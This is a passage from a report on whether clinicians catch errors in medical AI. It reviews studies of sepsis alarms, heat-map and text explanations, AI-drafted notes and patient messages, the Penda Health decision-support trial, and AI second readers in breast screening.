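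ImmunoScore is meant for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Sepsis is more common in that group, so a smaller share of alarms is false. If 30% of patients had sepsis, a model with the sensitivity and specificity in the Michigan example would be correct in about 60% of its alarms instead of 13%, although it may be harder to tell patients apart when all of them look infected. The software's role is also clearer, because the doctor suspected sepsis first and the score can't be credited with raising the suspicion. But a tool used this way can't detect sepsis in patients whose doctors don't suspect it.

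Epic's alarm is meant to find that patient, and it came as part of record software that hospitals already used. That doesn't exempt it from FDA regulation, but each hospital sets the alarm's threshold and may train the new model on its own data. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more false alarms or miss far more cases than it expected.

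Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. They report that in August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first. Kamran and colleagues had found a year and a half earlier that the first version was no better than chance at detecting sepsis before doctors did.

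## Do explanations help clinicians spot a wrong recommendation?

Criterion 4 of the US exemption and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act both assume that clinicians check software better when they know more about it. Extra information improves review only if it makes clinicians more likely to reject wrong recommendations without making them reject too many right ones. In most experiments so far, explanations have changed how much clinicians rely on the software but have not made them better at telling when it is wrong.

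### Four kinds of information

Suppose software reads a chest X-ray and reports pneumonia. Its maker could tell the doctor four quite different things.

| Kind of information | Example |
|---|---|
| How the maker validated the model | It was right for 90% of 5,000 adults at three hospitals |
| Which inputs it used | It used the X-ray and the patient's age, but had no temperature reading |
| How certain it is | It gives pneumonia a probability of 65% |
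| Why it gave this output | It highlights the lower left lung |

Validation results mainly help the doctor decide how much to trust the product. The other three can vary from case to case, so they could in principle help her find a case the software got wrong. The FDA's recommended disclosures for exempt software focus on validation and inputs, but most research has been about the reasons for an output.

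### How software makes a heat map

For medical images, the usual explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay showing which areas most influenced the AI's result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps, was the most common method, used in 20 of the studies.

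Grad-CAM works on neural networks that pass an image through layers of filters. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, and each grid records where in the image one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM first calculates how much the pneumonia score *y* would change if the values in grid *A*ₖ rose slightly. Averaging this over the grid's *n* squares gives the grid a weight:

*w*ₖ = (1/*n*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

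It then adds the grids together, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Finally, the software stretches the result over the X-ray and colours the high values red. In a common type of network, the grid is only seven squares by seven, so each square covers several centimetres of the patient's chest.

The map shows where the influential pixels are, but not what feature the network responded to there. A red patch over the lower left lung might mean that the network responded to cloudy lung tissue, the edge of the heart, or a texture that the X-ray machine produced. A doctor will naturally assume that it responded to the sign she would have looked for. And if the network misses a pneumonia, the map may be nearly blank, which gives her no reason to look in the right place.

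### Heat maps that were meant to look wrong

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps would help clinicians spot a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

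The clinicians assessed two of the cases without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0%. Six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps as well. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
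|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and whose heat map highlighted signs of low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the explanations obvious, because they pointed to areas of the X-ray unrelated to the patient's condition, and had expected participants to notice the bias.

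The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy by eleven percentage points. Adding heat maps recovered only about two of those points, and that difference could have been due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than without AI.

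*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy to argue against relying on explanations. Accuracy fell further without heat maps, so the experiment shows that they did little to offset the effect of a misleading model, not that they did harm.

One likely reason is that a clinician has to understand both what a heat map is and what a particular heat map implies about the model. A hospital doctor who sees red over a collarbone might think the heat map is imprecise and not realize that the model is using the wrong evidence. Most of the participants were people who make treatment decisions, and radiologists might have done better.

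### A box on the image or a typical example

Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two types of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. The local explanation, which concerns the individual patient, was a box drawn around the suspicious area. The global explanation, which concerns how the model works in general, was a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar.

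The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each reviewed eight X-rays and saw the AI's advice after looking at each image. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. The researchers made up the AI, and radiologists on the team prepared its explanations. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the reported accuracy.

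| | Box on the image | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors correct when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Doctors correct when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Wrongful override rate | 7.2% | 14.7% |
| Errors per 100 cases after review | 24.5 | 29.5 |

A doctor who accepted every AI suggestion would have made 25 errors per 100 cases. Doctors who saw boxes therefore did about as well as the AI alone, and those who saw typical examples did worse. The boxes helped by making doctors more willing to accept correct advice. They made no significant difference to how often doctors caught wrong suggestions, but each doctor saw only two of these, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

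The researchers also measured what they called simple trust, meaning how quickly a doctor moved towards or away from the AI's answer. Boxes led doctors to agree faster whether the advice was right or wrong, so they seem to make advice easier to accept but not easier to test. When the advice was wrong, doctors spent about 20 seconds on it if it came with a box and 24 seconds if it came with a typical example.

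Every doctor in this experiment saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either type is better than none. Other studies have made that comparison. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong.

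As with the reader studies, these overall results can hide a change in the catch rate, and few researchers have looked for one. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 33 studies measured whether clinicians understood the explanations and 33 measured trust, and about three-quarters of each group reported improvements. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI got wrong. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where its classification was deliberately wrong.

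Explanations may help more when clinicians can check them against the image. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread, reports that one type of explanation let radiologists find errors by verifying individual lesions, but didn't let them check how the software had combined the lesions into a stage. These findings come partly from interviews, so they are better evidence of how radiologists used the explanations than of how many errors they caught.

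### Reasons in words

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which are easier to question than a red patch on an image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's answers as a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it was wrong in 20% to 35% of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

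The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with a plain answer. They followed correct diagnoses more often when they saw the reasoning, and the model was also right slightly more often in that format. When the researchers considered only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

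Radiologists did much worse with the list of five diagnoses, following its leading diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. This finding casts doubt on the FDA's 2022 position that software should offer a list of options because people accept single answers too readily.

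*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, reports a similar pattern. Written explanations raised, from 69.9% to 74.6%, the share of correct advice that participants followed. Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Software can also cite sources, which gives a doctor something outside the model to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, first alone and then with a language model that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians rated whether each source supported the model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the model.

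Checking the sources evidently gave the physicians useful information. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But some sources appeared to support wrong answers. When a physician started with the right answer and the model was wrong, she kept her answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

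These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly vary how convincing the citations were. Physicians already persuaded by the model's answer may have judged its sources generously. No group received the same answers without citations, so the experiment doesn't show whether citations make physicians more or less likely to catch errors overall. The results do suggest that a doctor who opens the cited source can still be misled, in some cases by the source itself.

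### Can an explanation justify following the advice?

Two papers from 2021 anticipated much of this trouble. In one of them, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods can't justify relying on a particular output. A heat map leaves the clinician to guess which feature of the highlighted area affected the output, and people tend to assume it was a sensible one. The explanation can also be wrong, so the clinician has to question it as well as the recommendation. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can help developers find faults across many cases, but that trust in a product should come from thorough validation in diverse groups of patients.

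*Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes explainable models from interpretable ones. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow, such as a score that adds points for age and blood pressure. A doctor can recalculate the score and see why a patient scored highly. An explainable system makes predictions with a complex model and typically uses a second, simpler algorithm to approximate that model's behaviour. The approximation can't be perfect, because if it were, the complex model would be unnecessary.

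The reasons an explanation gives may not be the ones that produced the prediction. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still lists instability and poor fidelity to the model among the main failures of explanation methods. Babic and colleagues want regulators to demand more clinical trials of how devices perform in the hands of their intended users, instead of requiring explanations.

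They compare medical AI to drugs, which doctors prescribe without necessarily knowing the details of the trials, because they trust the FDA and other experts to have examined those details. This is a good reason to use a well-tested model that nobody can explain. But it doesn't help a clinician who is supposed to check each output, because she can't tell from test results which outputs are wrong. If test results are the best available reason to trust a model, the "independent review" in Criterion 4 has to come mostly from her own examination of the patient.

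Interpretable models might avoid the problem. Even a somewhat less accurate one could do more good than an opaque model if clinicians used it better. Babic and colleagues prefer interpretable models when fairness is at stake, such as when deciding who gets a scarce dialysis machine. Complex models are much more accurate at reading images, though, so the loss there could be too great.

### What uncertainty and validation data are for

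Defenders of disclosure can accept all of this and still want makers to reveal a model's validation results, inputs and uncertainty, since none of these is meant to reconstruct its reasoning. A doctor can use the validation results and inputs to see when the software is unsuitable or lacks data, and the uncertainty to decide which cases to check again.

There is good evidence that an AI's uncertainty is informative. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study of chest X-rays from patients with possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, found that physicians were more accurate than the AI when the AI's confidence was low. Having the AI read first and leave uncertain cases to physicians worked better than using either alone. But this strategy uses uncertainty to decide who reads a case, which is different from showing clinicians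 an uncertainty score and relying on them to use it well.

An invented example shows how the benefit of marking uncertain cases could disappear. An AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and marks 200 cases as uncertain, including 60 of its errors. Without the marks, a clinician catches 40 of the 100 errors. With them, she checks the uncertain cases more carefully and catches 36 of the 60 errors there. But if she relaxes on the other 800 cases and catches only 4 of their 40 errors, her total is still 40.

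Something like this may happen in practice. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies on telling clinicians how certain the AI is. In one, this information improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the stated certainty was high. The other seems to be the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, which can't settle the question because the AI's stated confidence was a random number between 65% and 94%.

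More recent evidence is also unconvincing. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts classified blood cells with uncertainty scores on display and still agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong. The study had no comparison without scores, so the scores may have helped a little. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a 2025 randomised trial, used a mock task in which pharmacists checked whether medicines had been filled correctly. Pharmacists whose AI showed its uncertainty were more likely than those whose AI didn't to reject correct medicines that the AI had advised them to accept.

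A newer approach, conformal prediction, gives a set of diagnoses that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A large set means the model is unsure. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is not yet clear how these sets affect people's decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. The results for GPT-4's list of five are a reason to test whether these sets encourage doctors to keep an open mind before assuming that they do.

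Clinicians do ask for validation data. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a 2026 interview study of a chest X-ray tool, one doctor wanted to know the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and the standard it had been compared with. Another said that a briefing on its high sensitivity reassured her when it reported a normal X-ray. That reassurance is reasonable on average, but she would feel equally reassured when the tool had missed something. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which sharing performance figures increased clinicians' trust, but increased trust isn't evidence that they caught more errors.

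### Which disclosures raise the catch rate?

| Disclosure | Effect on the catch rate |
|---|---|
| Heat maps and boxes | Tested, with no reliable improvement |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Tested, with no clear improvement over a plain answer |
| Cited sources | Unknown, but convincing citations accompany more acceptance of wrong advice |
| Uncertainty | Little evidence, and it may raise wrongful overrides |
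| Validation results | Apparently untested, though they can increase trust |
| Inputs used or missing | Apparently untested |

US law relies most heavily on the disclosures in the last two rows. Telling the doctor which inputs are missing is probably the most promising disclosure, because she may be able to fill that specific gap from the patient's notes. Researchers could test this fairly easily by withholding an important result from the software and telling only half of the clinicians that it is missing.

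The two positive safety results in the review by Ud Din and colleagues came from systems designed to keep clinicians from agreeing too easily. One deliberately added friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations, like opposing arguments in court. Both gave clinicians a reason to doubt the software's answer, whereas an ordinary explanation gives only reasons to accept it.

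## Can clinicians catch errors in text written by a language model?

A clinician who reviews a risk score has one number to accept or reject, but a visit note may contain twenty claims, such as a dose, a date or which leg hurts. If each claim has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 18% of such notes contain at least one error. In a note with one error, the reviewer has to find the wrong claim among the twenty, usually by comparing the text with the patient's record.

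Omissions are harder to find. If a draft note leaves out the chest pain a patient mentioned, nothing on the page looks wrong. The doctor has to remember the conversation or go back to the transcript, which is much of the work the software was supposed to save.

Language models also write errors as fluently as correct statements, so clinicians can't rely on clumsy wording to spot them. The explanation a model gives may not reflect how it produced its answer.

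Fixing prose takes more effort than rejecting a score, which may discourage clinicians from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people doing an AI-assisted labelling task were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work.

### Doctors with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors up to an hour to work through six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

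Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so doctors would have done far better by copying its answers.

This looks like the opposite of automation bias, but the trial can't show why the doctors lost the model's advantage. They may have rejected good advice. They may also have received worse advice, because they wrote their own questions, while the researchers had carefully refined the prompt used to test the model alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody tested these explanations. The model's task was also easier than a doctor's in a clinic, because clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the findings.

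Later trials with GPT-4 were more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, those who used the model scored higher on questions about what to do next for a patient. They also took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of this research. Everett and colleagues then built a version of GPT-4 for collaboration and tested it in *From Tool to Teammate*. Doctors did better with it than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. But *AI Consilium* notes that the doctors and the AI together were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

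### Deliberately wrong advice

None of those trials included deliberate errors, but the one reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) did. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

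Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

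That catch rate is higher than in most of the radiology experiments, but the conditions were favourable. Half of the advice was wrong, which should make doctors suspicious, and they had more than twelve minutes per case. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap between 90.5% and 62% may come from not having good advice, and the rest from being misled by bad advice.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 AI-trained doctors, again with errors in three of six cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they report that doctors who were shown warnings with the recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone. The warnings consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the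 researchers produced by averaging the verdicts of three other language models.

The result is promising, but the method probably works less well on natural errors than on planted ones. Other models can spot an error that a researcher wrote into the advice more easily than a mistake they would also make. The doctors may also have deferred to the traffic light instead of judging the advice for themselves.

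### Draft replies to patients

Doctors can now use language models to draft replies to patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 US primary care doctors would catch mistakes in such drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each doctor reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed the signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 doctors flagged the error.

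In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each error, and the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors on average. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine) sent each flawed draft without any edits, so at least four others edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edited drafts as checked would therefore overestimate how well its doctors are reviewing. California's AB 3030 has the same weakness because it waives the AI notice once a licensed provider has read and reviewed a message.

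Only one doctor caught all four errors, yet 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. The sample was small, and no real patients were waiting for replies. Still, a catch rate of about a third is poor when the doctors only had to read and correct the messages.

In real clinics, doctors often don't use AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in pilots, and that nearly all drafts needed editing. The quality of the drafts may explain this. In a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, AI drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate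 medical details, as Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*.

Clinicians evidently don't send every draft as written. But noticing the missed ketoacidosis is harder than noticing that a draft is too long, because it requires thinking through the child's symptoms from scratch.

### When the clinician decides first

A clinic can reverse the order, so that the clinician makes the decision and the software looks for mistakes in it. Let *h* be the clinician's own error rate, *d* the share of those errors that the software flags, and *r* the share of flagged errors that she then corrects. Let *w* be the share of her correct decisions that she wrongly changes because of a false flag. The error rate after the check is

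*h*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *h*)*w*

Suppose a clinician errs in 30% of visits, the software flags half of her errors, she corrects half of those, and false flags lead her to change 2% of her correct decisions to wrong ones. Her error rate falls from 30% to about 24%. If the software misses an error, the patient gets the same care he would have had without the software. But when the AI writes the first draft, its errors reach the patient unless someone catches them.

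If the order is reversed, so that the software checks the clinician's work, clinicians may become careless because they expect the software to catch their slips. This order also saves no labour, since the clinician still does all the original work.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of such a system at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As an officer fills in the record, a tool called AI Consult sends the entries to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns. The officer can choose whether to open a yellow signal, but she has to acknowledge a red one, which appears in a pop-up. She can still leave her decision unchanged.

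Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 records without knowing who had used AI. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Per 100 visits, between five and six fewer had a diagnostic error and about seven fewer had a treatment error.

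At first, clinicians who saw the alerts left a red signal unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues for whom the software ran silently. Penda then sped up the tool, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other group. In the formula's terms, Penda raised *r* by managing people as well as by improving the software.

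A green signal did not reliably mean that the diagnosis or treatment was correct. The raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final signal on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those where its final signal on treatment was green. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed with each other. Clinicians showed no sign of growing careless during the study. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%, so they seem to have learned from it.

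Staff reported no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In three cases the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one where a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. An infant with low oxygen died after several red alerts that the clinician may never have seen.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped write it. The raters judged written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so better notes may account for some of the improvement. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

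A second trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and measured what happened to them. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and made better decisions, but ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. With only about 100 failures in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Most primary care patients also recover from minor illnesses even if their treatment isn't ideal.

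Individual patients can still gain a lot. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. But clinicians need to check the alerts too. According to epocrates, reviewers judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, which leaves fewer than 100 that a clinician might have been right to ignore.

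Clinicians who decide before seeing a model's advice can still be misled by it. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had answered correctly on their own changed their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the language model was wrong. That model answered every question, while AI Consult interrupts only when it detects a serious problem, so clinicians using it have fewer occasions to abandon a good decision because of bad advice.

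### A physician who approves every message

Google has tested a system in which the AI talks to the patient but a physician must approve any advice. This is closer supervision than with the insulin app UpDoc, whose clinicians set the rules beforehand. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, g-AMIE, which runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It questions the patient by text but gives no diagnosis or treatment advice. It then writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. A physician can read the whole conversation, edit both documents, and send the message or arrange a follow-up.

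Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. g-AMIE, a group of early-career doctors, and a separate group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants all did the same job under the same rules. After the physician's review, independent doctors rated the overall result higher for g-AMIE than for either human group.

The reviewing physician's edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios (7%) and made them worse in 13. When early-career doctors had written the note, edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of scenarios. This is roughly what the formula at the start of this report predicts for better drafts.

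The ratings may understate the quality of the physicians' edits. Some edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by cutting the justification for a diagnosis, and the raters may have marked the notes down for lacking that text. In the examples that Vedadi and colleagues examined, physicians consistently removed details that the AI had made up, which was easy to do because the transcript was on the same screen.

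g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that the scenarios listed as worth asking about, more than either human group did. The transcript wouldn't contain answers to questions that weren't asked, so the overseeing physician would have to notice the gaps and contact the patient. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but they still found it tiring.

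### Does review get harder as errors become rarer?

Biro and colleagues suspected that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This is plausible, but neither their study nor the other experiments described here tested it by varying the share of flawed drafts. Errors were also far from rare, at 22% of the drafts in their study and half of the altered recommendations in the two trials from Pakistan.

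The closest evidence on rare errors comes from images. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists did worse in 12 readings because they adopted the AI's error. So specialists can catch rare errors, at least when they can see the tissue themselves and know they are in a trial. A doctor reviewing forty messages at the end of the day may be less careful.

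Patients may be better off with a more accurate model even if doctors catch a smaller share of its errors. If 22% of drafts contain an error and doctors catch a third of them, about 15 flawed messages per 100 reach patients. If a better model makes errors in 1% of drafts, fewer than one flawed message per 100 reaches patients even when doctors catch only a tenth. Review then stops about one flawed message per 1,000 drafts, and most of the safety comes from the model.

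Newer models make fewer errors. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study worked with Llama 4 Scout, but the study also compared several models on questions drawn from recent case reports. With the same search tool, Llama 4 answered 62.2% correctly and GPT-5 answered 80.5%, making about half as many errors. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-5.1, the newest model in these experiments, are all well behind the models now available. But clinics don't always use the strongest model. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because clinicians need feedback before they tell the patient what happens next.

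The trial with ChatGPT-5.1 used planted errors, so it doesn't show whether doctors can catch the mistakes that a newer model makes on its own. Studying those mistakes will take a lot of work. If one draft in 500 contains a serious error, researchers would have to check about 50,000 drafts against the patients' records to find 100 errors.

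## What happens when AI replaces one of two readers in breast screening?

In most European breast-screening programmes, two people read every mammogram, so each reader already has someone checking their work. Breast radiologists are scarce, and AI could take over much of the second reading. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of thousands of women in ordinary clinics, and the evidence includes cancers that appeared after screening.

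### Why two people read each mammogram

In double reading, arbitration settles disagreements about whether to recall a woman for further tests. Local rules vary. In Germany, a suspicion by either reader leads to a conference of both readers and a head radiologist (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Of the two London centres studied by Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, one arbitrated only disagreements, while the other also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall.

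A screening reader may look at hundreds of mammograms a week, nearly all of them normal, so cancers are easy to miss. Adding a second reader, with arbitration, raises the number of cancers found by roughly 6% to 15%. The second reader also adds false alarms, but arbitration removes many of them. In the London cases, at least one of the two human readers wanted to recall 8.7% of the women without cancer, and arbitration reduced this to 3.5%. The arbitrators also dismissed about 7% of the cancers that the original screening had found.

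In the US, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. An American clinic would add AI to a single reader, so European results on replacing one of two readers don't show what would happen there.

A second reader helps only by noticing cancers that the first reader missed. Suppose each reader misses a quarter of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both readers miss about 6% of cancers. If they always miss the same ones, the second reader finds none of the cancers the first missed. Real readers fall in between, because a faint cancer is hard for everyone to see. Programmes also differ in how well they protect readers' independence. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

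### Four ways to bring in AI

| What the AI does | Main study | Do readers see its result before judging? | Randomised? | Did it replace human readings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as the second reader | ScreenTrustCAD | No | No | No, two radiologists still read everything |
| Sorts women into single or double reading | MASAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most women |
| Tags normal cases and raises an alarm about missed ones | PRAIM | They see the tag before and the alarm after | No | No |
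| Acts as a third reader | GEMINI | No, only a later review panel does | No | No |

MASAI is the only one of these studies that both assigned women at random and removed human readings, so it deserves the most weight.

### AI as the second reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study published in 2023, two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram, and the radiologists couldn't see the AI's result. Any of the three could send a case to a consensus discussion. Diagnostic Imaging (2023) reports that 6,002 of the 55,581 women had a mammogram judged abnormal. After discussion, radiologists recalled 1,716 women, 269 of whom had cancer.

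Because both radiologists and the AI read every exam, the researchers could work out what any pair would have found. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that one radiologist and the AI would have found 261 of the 269 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. By subtraction, replacing the second radiologist with the AI would have found 19 cancers that only the AI flagged and missed eight that only that radiologist flagged. It would also have reduced recalls by about 4%.

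The radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD knew that a colleague was reading the same mammograms, so the study can't show how a radiologist would behave as the only human reader. She might look more carefully, or she might relax because the AI is there to catch what she misses.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been more accurate. The radiologists in the consensus discussion may also have demanded stronger evidence before acting on a flag from the AI than on one from a radiologist, in which case they probably dismissed some real cancers.

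### AI that decides how many people look

In MASAI, also Swedish, the AI gave each mammogram in the intervention group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian study. The radiologists could see the score, and Lund University says the AI also marked suspicious findings. Women in the control group had ordinary double reading without AI.

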